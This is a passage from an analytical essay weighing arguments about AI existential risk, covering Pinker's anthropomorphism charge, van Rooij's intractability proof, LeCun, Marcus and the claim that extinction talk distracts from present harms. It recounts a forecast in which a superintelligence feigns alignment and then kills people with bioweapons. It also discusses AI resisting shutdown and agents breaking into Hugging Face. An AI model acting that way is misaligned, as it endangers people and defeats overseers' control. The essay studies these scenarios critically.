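Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, makes a more radical objection. He accepts that AI carries the ordinary dangers of engineering, as bridges and chemical plants do. But he thinks the special fear of AI depends on taking ill-defined human traits, such as consciousness, intentionality and general intelligence, and imagining "super" versions of them. This only makes sense, he says, if there is something it is like to be the machine, as there is for a bat or a salamander, and if the machine's experience is richer than ours in some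 respect. He is willing to suppose that a computer could meet the first condition, but he does not think the systems now being built do.

Rao also doubts that we can get to superintelligence by extending something measurable, such as how many moves ahead a program looks. He points out that a printed bus timetable "thinks" a thousand moves ahead, which by that measure would make it smarter than a person who cannot memorise it.

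### What the Karlsruhe review found

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), three researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Fribourg, examined how common such assumptions are in the academic literature. On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for work on AI and existential risk, catastrophic risk, human extinction or loss of control. The search returned 233 records. They removed 45 duplicates, excluded 78 records based on their abstracts and another 29 while reading the papers themselves, which left 81. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, using a common coding sheet to record how it defined AI and its risks, how it handled time and probability, and what social and material conditions it took into account.

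Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people, using Turing's imitation game, contests at chess and Go, or lists of abilities at which a machine would have to beat us. "A considerable proportion" also connect the loss of control with inner states such as consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. One of these papers predicts that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Another divides the future into the periods before and after machines become self-conscious. Bareis and colleagues object that the papers tend to assume such states without explaining how more computing performance would produce them. They also found that almost none of the papers discuss the investment, chips, institutions and politics that any future for AI depends on.

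The mistake Pinker describes does occur in peer-reviewed journals, but the review is less informative about the main argument for the danger. Comparing a machine's abilities with ours is not the same as attributing our motives to it. In one passage that Bareis and colleagues quote as an example, Dung writes that a dangerous system would presumably have to surpass people in areas such as planning, persuasion, hacking and science, none of which is a feeling or a drive.

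The sample is also an odd place to look for the best version of the argument, because Bareis and colleagues deliberately limited it to indexed articles while acknowledging that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Even if every author in the sample believed that AI would become conscious, the danger might not depend on consciousness. To find out, one would have to remove that belief from each argument and check whether the conclusion still followed.

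### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

Pinker expressed scepticism about AI catastrophe in *Enlightenment Now*, his 2018 book on human progress. *We're told to fear robots*, an extract published in Popular Science, included the line "The robot uprising is a myth." In another essay adapted from the book, Pinker listed robots that enslave us and AI that turns us into raw materials among modern doomsdays, alongside nanobots and teenagers who brew a genocidal virus.

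In 2022 he and Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger, took opposite sides in a wider argument about whether larger language models would keep improving. The following year Pinker criticised the community that produces the scenarios as well as the scenarios themselves. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that discussions of the threat are "unmoored from evolutionary biology", cognitive psychology and the history of technology. He thought the people involved start with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another.

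On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on the social network X to a public debate. He said Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous" enough. He also accused Pinker of making or repeating the claim that they fear AI only because they are male.

Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that formal debates are a spectator sport that rewards zingers and engages "the psychology of dominance". He apologised for any unintended offence, said he admired Alexander, and denied having called him names. But he stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, including the paperclip machine that uses our bodies as raw material.

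The letter repeated the charge that such scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news item based on a report in The Decoder. Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. The dangers he took seriously were bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints. He thought careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control would do more to address them than talk of doom.

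Alexander replied with an open letter of his own. He wrote that he had proposed a debate because California law forbids duels, not to find the truth, and he called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable. He promised to answer the original letter's four arguments in order. The first was about what intelligence is, and Alexander answered that each GPT model had plainly been more intelligent than the last, whatever the philosophical difficulties with the word.

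Pinker (2026) returned to the subject on 23 November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. It opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's two endings, a superintelligence waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It gives them cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. Then, in mid-2030, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because they have become an obstacle to its expanding factories and solar panels. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

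The passage tests the charge well because it mentions no hatred, pride or pleasure in power. The machine kills people because they are in the way. Pinker could still object that an unlimited appetite for factories is suspiciously human, since he counts amassing resources among the goals that natural selection gave us. Alexander's side would reply that, given instrumental convergence, a machine could seek resources without inheriting the appetite. The two sides then disagree about whether a trained system would have a project that large and whether it would care about anything that could hold it back, not about whether machines have feelings.

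### How risk theorists answer the charge

People who fear superintelligence have long rejected the idea that the danger comes from malevolent robots. Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told LeCun in 2016 that he knew of no one who was worried about malevolent AI. He said they were worried about instrumental convergence, with harm to people as a by-product. A decade later Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, still had to explain to readers of The Dispatch, an online magazine, that the "doomers" do not think malice is necessary.

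Muehlhauser quoted Stuart Russell's more technical statement of the worry. When a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. If one of those matters to us, the result may be very bad.

For example, a factory's control system might decide how much water, w, to take from a river, between 0 and 100 units. The factory's output is 10√w, and the system's objective counts only output. A town downstream loses 1 for every unit of water taken.

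Objective counts output only: w = 100, output 100, loss to the town 100, net value 0

Objective is output minus the town's loss, 10√w − w: w = 25, output 50, loss to the town 25, net value 25

With the first objective, the system takes the whole river, because every extra unit of water adds a little output. It is not hostile to the town, which does not appear in its objective. The second problem takes no more skill to solve than the first, and the same search procedure would solve both, as long as someone includes the water in the second.

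Pinker considers this version of the fear self-refuting. He says it assumes engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. It also assumes an AI that can rearrange matter but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. He argues that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and work out what a speaker intends.

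He is right about the blunders, and the most pessimistic writers agree with him. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the story of an AI that wipes out humanity because it never realised that people would mind. A system that predicts the world well would know exactly what its operators had meant, and the fear is that it would not care.

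Intelligence can help a system balance the goals it has, but the factory system cannot weigh the town's interest against output if nothing in its objective refers to the town. Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something supports this, and is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

Pinker's remaining claim is that engineers would not be so foolish. In 2019 he could point to the twentieth century, when regulation and better design cut deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents by more than 95 per cent. But in his September letter he admitted that AI companies have released products more recklessly than he expected. That weakens his argument considerably, because he cannot rely as much on the companies' caution, though he can still rely on governments and courts to impose some.

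### The opposite mistake

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject anthropomorphic arguments that favour their own conclusion, such as the argument that AI systems will resent working without pay and take revenge. A machine can be highly intelligent without the brain circuits that underlie human vengefulness. It can also lack the circuits behind our sense of fairness, so it is just as anthropomorphic to expect a superintelligence to be kind to us, or too wise to harm us. Pinker does not make this mistake. He expects engineers to make AI safe, as they have made other technology safe, and does not assume that it will be kind by nature.

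A related error, called "mechanomorphism", is to assume that a machine must behave the way we imagine machines behaving. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, said that no machine would ever beat him, because a program could not have intuition and imagination. In a 1996 match, the IBM computer Deep Blue offered him a pawn, and he called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match but lost the next one, in 1997. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of continuations, and some of the best ones looked inspired, even though it had no feeling for the position or passion for chess.

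The Quillette essay concedes that Bostrom's superintelligence needs no hatred or other feelings to be dangerous. But it asks how a machine without feelings could value novelty or make real discoveries, since people evaluate things by how they feel about them. Deep Blue shows that a system without feelings can find a chess move that strikes an expert as creative. But chess is a closed game with fixed rules, so the example does not prove that the same is possible in every field.

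### Feelings, drives and goals

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "anthropomorphise" in three different senses. It may mean attributing feelings to a machine, attributing evolved drives to it, or only describing its behaviour as directed at a goal.

Freire and colleagues point out that psychologists separate experience, which includes feelings such as fear, resentment, pain and pleasure, from agency, which covers abilities such as planning and self-control. Someone can think that a system plans well without thinking that it feels anything. Whether a computer could have feelings is an unsettled philosophical question, but the shutdown calculation did not depend on the computer having any.

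Evolved drives include the urge to dominate rivals and the urge to stay alive for its own sake. Pinker's objection is strongest against claims that an AI would have these drives. The argument that an AI would want to rule because intelligent beings generally do relies on one family of examples, all of which evolved. The objection may not apply to an exact software copy of a human brain, which would presumably have human drives, or to a model trained on human writing, which might pick up human patterns of behaviour from it. In those cases, expecting human-like behaviour would be a prediction based on how the system was made.

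The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered the standard account of the remaining practice. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. We can work from its physics, which for a chess computer would mean following the electric currents through its chips. We can work from its design, by reading the program. Or we can take the "intentional stance", treating the system as if it had beliefs and goals and asking what it would be rational for it to do. Someone playing against a chess program can't use either of the first two methods in the few minutes available for a move. It works much better to assume that the program wants to win and can see that the player's queen is undefended.

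On this view, we are justified in saying that a system has a goal when doing so predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives we can actually use. A simple way to check is to put an obstacle in the system's path. A chess program will look for another way to win if you defend your queen, while Rao's bus timetable will go on listing the same buses if you close a road. This gives us a reason to credit the program with a goal and deny one to the timetable, without asking what it is like to be either of them.

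The intentional stance also helps with the Hugging Face attack. Investigators can check the records to see whether the agents shared information and tried new routes when old ones failed. If they did, it is reasonable to say that the agents were working towards a result. Dario Amodei's phrase "fanatically devoted" adds an attitude that those records could not establish. Kaplan is right to object to the phrase, but his objection does not apply to describing the agents' behaviour as goal-directed.

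The opposite danger is that a convenient way of speaking about a machine turns into a theory of how it works. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence, but they insist that the term does not imply human-like intentions or moral responsibility. They also note that language models can become less accurate over long conversations. If treating a model as if it had a goal works well for an hour, that is not yet evidence that the same goal would govern its behaviour for a year, as many accounts of takeover require.

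### Which fears the charge defeats

The charge therefore has very different effects on different versions of the fear, and it also counts against one common reassurance.

| Claim | What it attributes to the machine | Effect of the charge |
|---|---|---|
| AI will come to hate us, or resent how we treat it | Feelings | Defeats it, unless someone shows how the feelings would arise |
| AI will want to rule because intelligent beings do | An evolved drive | Defeats it |
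| AI will resist shutdown because it could not finish its task | Goal-directed behaviour | Misses it |
| AI will use up something we need because its objective leaves that out | Goal-directed behaviour | Misses it |
| AI will be too wise or too kind to harm us | Human moral feeling | Defeats it |

Pinker can fairly say that defenders of the surviving versions of the argument must explain where the dangerous goal would come from. He has ruled out evolution as a source, since computers do not descend from animals that fought over mates and territory. But training by reward also selects for behavior, and if holding on to resources or getting around an obstacle raises the score, training can strengthen those habits.

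## The case that current methods will not reach human-level intelligence

Training by reward can make a system dangerous only if it can also make the system capable, and some researchers think current methods will fall well short of human-level intelligence. If they are right, the first premise of the argument for the danger is false, at least until somebody invents a better method.

These critics make different claims. Some say that nobody can build a machine with human-like cognition, meaning one that would behave as people do across the full range of situations they face. Others deny that machines will reach human-level performance, which means getting results as good as ours by any method. Still others criticise only large language models. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a list of published arguments, uses a performance standard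 under which unaided machines would have to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It excludes arguments that a machine might perform as well as people and still lack some inner feature.

The danger also depends on performance. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without thinking like him, and a machine that could plan and hack better than we can would be no safer because it thought differently. An argument that current methods will not produce human-like cognition could therefore be sound but offer little reassurance.

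### A proof that nobody can learn human behaviour from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the boldest claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, and offer a mathematical proof for it. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that reproduces it exists in principle, but they argue that no one could find that program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

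They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. The situations are strings of up to n binary digits, so n measures how complicated they can be. From these examples she must find an algorithm A, written as a program no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

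Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and A has to beat that by a margin of ε(n). The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Dr. Ingenia needs only a similarly small probability of finding A.

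The other conditions are just as generous. Her data contain no errors or bias, she may use any learning method, even one nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable algorithm exists. Van Rooij and colleagues make her task this easy on purpose, reasoning that if it is infeasible under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers using text from the internet.

A problem is intractable, roughly, if every method of solving it takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need 40 trillion years to finish the second.

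To show that Dr. Ingenia's problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to another problem, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive a stream of pairs, each made of a string x and a single digit y, and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. (With n at 100 and a typical choice of constant, "noticeably" means being right more than 50.1 per cent of the time.) We have to say which is true. Although the two cases are so different, Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one.

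The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the stream from Perfect-vs-Chance, with each x as a "situation" and each y as a "behaviour".
3. Test the algorithm it produces on fresh pairs. Repeat this many times and keep the best algorithm.
4. If the best algorithm clearly beats a coin, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no such program.

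Dr. Ingenia's method would thus solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since nothing can do that, she cannot have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They extend this to particular abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also argue that engineers could not build a mind from separately learned parts, because a fast way to make and combine the parts would be a fast way to make the whole.

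### The gap between human behaviour and arbitrary data

The problem with the second step, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, is that it takes a method assumed to learn human behaviour and applies it to a stream of data that may have nothing to do with humans. A child who can pick up any human language will not necessarily learn to read encrypted messages. Similarly, a method could work well on human behaviour and fail on the streams that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard.

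Guerzhoy shows that if we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label", the proof's steps would also prove that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled images. Neural networks have been learning to do this since 2012. The same steps would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

If van Rooij and colleagues let the data be arbitrary, their proof is valid but shows only that some patterns are infeasible to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. If they restrict the data to human behaviour, they have not shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to the restricted problem.

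Their one restriction on the data is that a computer must be able to generate the examples efficiently. But as Guerzhoy replies, this allows plenty of data that no human would ever produce. A more interesting defence is that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour must include some patterns that are impossible to learn. But it is not obvious that people do carry out arbitrary algorithms, and if the examples include what people write down along the way, learning may become much easier. If the examples leave out the working, we can construct hopeless cases, such as predicting messages encrypted with a secret key, but a machine's failure at those would be weak evidence about its intelligence.

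Any repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. No method is best for all possible data, but convolutional networks, whose design suits natural images, learn to recognise objects far more easily than a blind search through programs would suggest. Nobody has proved or disproved that there is a design that suits human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy says he has not shown that AGI is feasible.

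The low standard in the proof also weakens its conclusion. If replies are 20 words long and drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁸⁰ possible replies. If 10³⁰ of them were acceptable answers to a given question, a random guess would be acceptable once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. A chatbot that gave a sensible answer once in a million attempts would beat chance by a factor of 10⁴⁴, and chatbots do much better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that such successes come from easy tests, and that the systems remain wrong in exponentially many situations. But there are exponentially many situations in total. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ of them, a system that handled 99 per cent correctly would still be wrong in about 10²⁸. The theorem is about what happens as situations become ever more complex, so no single test can refute it, but for the same reason it cannot show that a particular system has reached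 its limit.

So far, defenders of the proof have not closed the gap in it. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in Current Directions in Psychological Science, restates the conclusion without weakening it and predicts that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds a more general reply to claims of intractability. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures that talk and reason. If producing such creatures is intractable, either our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident or the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions is false. This reply is weaker than it looks against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution only had to produce something that survived, not copy an existing population of humans from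 samples of their behaviour. But engineers don't have to copy humans either. Reinforcement learning rewards a program for solving a problem, whether or not a person would have solved it that way, and their proof does not apply to a machine that performs well without being human-like.

### Whether mathematics can model a mind

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith offer a different argument that AGI is impossible. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in steps. The brain is a complex system. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. No such model of a complex system is possible. Therefore no machine will match or exceed human intelligence.

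In Landgrebe and Smith's sense, a complex system's behaviour depends on more than its last one or two steps, and we lose information if we describe it by averages over time or space. Conversation is an example. What someone means by "fine" may depend on a remark from an hour ago, and we can't learn about that remark by averaging over other people's conversations. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to any conversation taken as a whole. Rapaport answers that ChatGPT arguably does produce such responses, though he distinguishes producing them from understanding them.

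Rapaport's main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith use "cannot" in two ways. They provide evidence that we do not currently know how to model complex systems, and conclude that nobody ever could. They compare this claim to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but they give no comparable proof. They also argue that any new mathematics for the task would have to be more far-reaching than calculus, and that leading figures, including the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, have ruled it out. Rapaport replies that people who lived before calculus could not have imagined that either. He also found that a textbook on complex systems which Landgrebe and Smith cite rejects the view that such systems are incomprehensible.

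The premise about emulation is even more doubtful. Rapaport distinguishes between emulating a system, which means reproducing how it works in detail, and simulating it, which requires only the same outputs for the same inputs. Most AI researchers would be happy with simulation. A self-driving car is good enough if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers do, even without a model of a driver's brain or a mathematical guarantee that it will never crash.

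Landgrebe and Smith insist on accuracy because, they say, the predictions of even an approximate model of a complex system drift away from reality exponentially fast, so the model must fail. This is a serious problem for anyone who makes one prediction and never updates it. Weather forecasters deal with it by feeding in new measurements every few hours, and people also get by with partial models of the world that they keep correcting. Rapaport thinks that any mind has to leave most things out, since one that tried to take account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

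Landgrebe and Smith intend their conclusion to cover human-level performance, and it would be very reassuring if true. But they infer it from a claim about copying the brain, and that inference is the weakest part of their argument. Ruling the world also doesn't require a perfect model of it, since people have conquered one another throughout history with very poor models of the human brain.

### Errors that accumulate

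Yann LeCun, who in 2016 compared a robot takeover to a car that someone had built without brakes, has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as people. His complaint is about language models. In lectures from 2023 he argued that they are bound to go wrong because they produce their answers one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

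P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that a 500-token answer contains no errors is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. Under the same assumption, a longer answer is even less likely to be correct.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are too strong. Errors tend to cluster because some questions are much harder than others. If a model writes 500-token answers, and makes 100 errors in one answer out of every twenty and none in the rest, its average error rate is still 1 per cent per token, but 95 per cent of its answers are correct.

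A model can also notice a mistake and go back. If it catches and repairs a fraction q of its errors, the effective error rate falls from e to e(1 − q), and the result changes dramatically:

| Share of errors the model repairs | Correct over 500 tokens | Correct over 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | Practically never |
| 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |

The right-hand column shows the part of LeCun's argument that still holds. Repair delays the decay but does not prevent it, so an agent that works for weeks needs a much better repair rate than one that answers a question. This matters for accounts of takeover in which a system carries out a long plan without a mistake.

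Outside checks help more than self-correction does. If a program can test the final result, as a compiler tests code or Lean tests a proof, the model can try again when it fails. Even with a success rate of 0.7 per cent, 700 independent attempts have about a 99 per cent chance of including a correct one, and the checker will find it. This doesn't work for a business strategy or a plan to deceive someone, where the only test may be to carry it out.

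LeCun proposes instead giving machines a world model, a network that learns to predict how a situation will change if the system takes a particular action. It would predict only the features that matter, such as that a falling glass will hit the floor and probably break, rather than every pixel of the scene. The system could then try many sequences of actions inside the model and choose the one with the best predicted result.

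Guerzhoy interprets LeCun's 2022 paper on this design as claiming that human-level language requires a world model and that language models do not have one. A large enough neural network can approximate a very wide range of functions, presumably including a world model, so the question is whether it can learn one from text alone, which no theorem settles. Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of arguments against language models are really claims about what a model can learn, even when they seem to be about what it could ever represent. Developers also no longer rely on text alone. They train models on images and reward them for successful actions, which gives the models some information about the effects of their actions.

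If LeCun is right, language models will not become superintelligent, but that is little comfort to people who fear superintelligence. The machine he proposes instead would search for the actions that best serve an objective, which makes it closer than a chatbot to the agent in the shutdown calculation. LeCun would build safety limits into the objective, so safety would again depend on whether engineers can specify an objective correctly.

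### Generalisation and rules

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised neural networks since well before language models became popular. He argues that they learn statistical patterns where people learn rules, which makes them unreliable on cases unlike those in their training. For example, suppose a simple network is trained to copy four-digit binary numbers that all end in 0. It copies 0110 and 1100 perfectly, but when given 0111 it returns 0110, because the part of the network responsible for the last digit has learned to produce 0 whatever the input. A person would have learned the rule "repeat the number", which applies to any number.

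According to AI Impacts, Marcus argued in a 2018 paper that neural networks need far more data than people do, transfer little of what they learn to new tasks, and cannot easily distinguish causes from correlations. He thought intelligence relies on some innate knowledge and recommended hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic components, which manipulate explicit rules and variables as ordinary computer programs do.

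One can answer such arguments by denying that the ability is necessary or by arguing that current methods can produce it. The first answer applies to the need for data. A machine that learns slowly may still perform very well if it has read more than any person could in a thousand lifetimes, and in fields where a program can check the answers, it can generate its own practice. Marcus's complaint then applies mainly to fields where data are scarce and mistakes are hard to detect.

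Engineers have partly taken Marcus's advice about symbolic rules. An agent with a command line can write and run a program that copies numbers such as 0111 correctly. Marcus can fairly call this a hybrid system, though his opponents can just as fairly say that it required no new kind of design, since a language model learned when to use the tool through the usual training. Either way, the agent now has access to exact rules. The remaining doubt is whether it will choose the right rule in an unfamiliar situation, which the tool can't do for it.

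Marcus's argument is about performance as well as resemblance to people, so it is more directly relevant to the danger than the intractability proof. But Marcus predicts unreliability, and an unreliable system can still do harm. A hacking agent that fails nine times out of ten may break in on the tenth attempt, though unreliability is better protection against a plan that has to work the first time.

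### Inventions that nobody has made yet

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, makes a more modest claim. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible. If one is possible, he thinks we are "many, many key technical innovations away" and that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough. His claim is about superintelligence, so he could still accept that machines will match people at a great deal of work. He also does not say that people will be unable to make the missing innovations.

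His view has some historical support. AI Impacts cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who observed that pioneers of one AI method after another had made optimistic predictions and been disappointed. It also cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who pointed out in 2018 that physicists took 99 years to detect the gravitational waves Einstein had predicted, and guessed that human-level AI would take hundreds of years. These comparisons are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. But they depend heavily on the choice of examples, and Brooks could have picked an invention that arrived sooner than experts expected.

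Newport also emphasises that AI is much more than language models. He says that systems that win games, predict protein structures and drive cars have very little to do with LLMs. This is true, but it makes his claim narrower than it first appears. Those systems mostly rely on neural networks too, and engineers could combine the techniques behind them with language models. To show that current methods in general will fall short, Newport would have to explain why such combinations will not work either, and he does not name the innovations he thinks are missing.

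AI companies answer that their models will help to find whatever is missing. Newport calls this a "rhetorical crutch" and a reheated version of an idea from the 1960s, meaning I. J. Good's machine that designs better machines. He is right that "the AI will work it out" does not describe a method. But the idea's age is not evidence against it, and Good had no machine that could write software. We can measure whether AI can now speed up AI research by looking at what the systems contribute and how much of it their makers have to correct.

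If we don't know what the missing innovations are, we also can't say how many "many, many" is or how long each will take. Newport's ignorance argument therefore works against people who are certain that superintelligence is a few years away, but it does not support his own confidence that it is very distant.

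## The case that talk of extinction misdirects attention

Newport disputes the prediction that superintelligence is close. Other critics object less to the prediction than to its effect on public debate. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball thinks the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He says the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and taught the public to respond with awe.

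Critics of talk about extinction make four claims, often together. Such talk draws attention away from the harm that AI does now. It advertises AI by implying that the technology is powerful enough to kill everyone. It helps AI companies shape the rules that will govern them. And it implies that the people who build AI are the only experts on its dangers. One can accept any of these claims without the others, and all four could be true even if the danger were real.

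### Whether present harms get less attention

In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023), the linguist Emily Bender wanted regulators to rely on science about real harms instead of "glorified press releases about existential risks". She told the BBC that AI companies say "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and exploited workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). The AI researcher Timnit Gebru also sees talk of extinction as a diversion, and points out that some of the people warning of it have invested heavily in AI.

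El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes the complaint more systematic. He separates already observable risks, such as lost jobs, biased systems and the concentration of computing power in a few firms, from speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. He argues that mixing the two wastes money on controls that nobody can design before the threatening machine exists, and persuades people to accept present harms in order to avert a future apocalypse. The point about controls goes too far. Outsiders can audit a laboratory's safety procedures before a superintelligence exists, and such an audit might have been useful before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

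Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed this "Distraction Argument" so that they could test it:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
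2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The conclusion follows, so everything depends on the premises. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Executives do have a loud voice in AI policy, as they have in many industries. As for legislation, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letters of 2023 and 2025, so he has a stake in the answer.)

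Their reply about investment is convincing, but the one about legislation has become less so since Sanders and Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Nathalie Maréchal regretted that Sanders, a long-standing advocate for labour, had bought into the story "hook, line, and sinker". To show that this is a distraction, however, critics would have to identify a labour or privacy measure that it displaced.

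Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge some trade-offs. Cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data may be urgent for someone worried about discrimination but useless against an AI takeover. In other cases, the same work serves both purposes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now can make other existential risks worse. If so, reducing that damage also reduces those risks.

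### An experimental test

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on the public. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

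People who read the extinction headlines rated AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. The table shows how their ratings of *immediate* harms changed. The p-value is the chance of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
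| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. It also did not reappear in the third study, the largest. Participants generally thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

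This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers care less about deepfakes or lost jobs. But the participants read five headlines and answered straight away, which is very different from living through months of coverage. They could also raise all their ratings at once, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. Freire and colleagues similarly note that the result leaves open what happens to funding, regulatory attention and institutional agendas, which is where Bender and El Louadi think the damage occurs.

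These ratings also don't show whether AI has pushed nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises out of people's minds, as the economist Tim Harford worries in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about other social issues, but their article reports only the ratings of AI.

Critics who call extinction risk a distraction cannot set its probability aside as completely as Ball suggests, because whether it deserves less attention than it gets depends on how likely and how close the danger is. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) put urgent harms first both because resources were limited and because it found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even at the level of a human technician. El Louadi relied on a similar claim in November 2025. By September 2026, Amodei was citing AI's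 contribution to AI research as a reason to slow down. If he is even partly right, the ranking needs to be reconsidered.

### Whether fear sells

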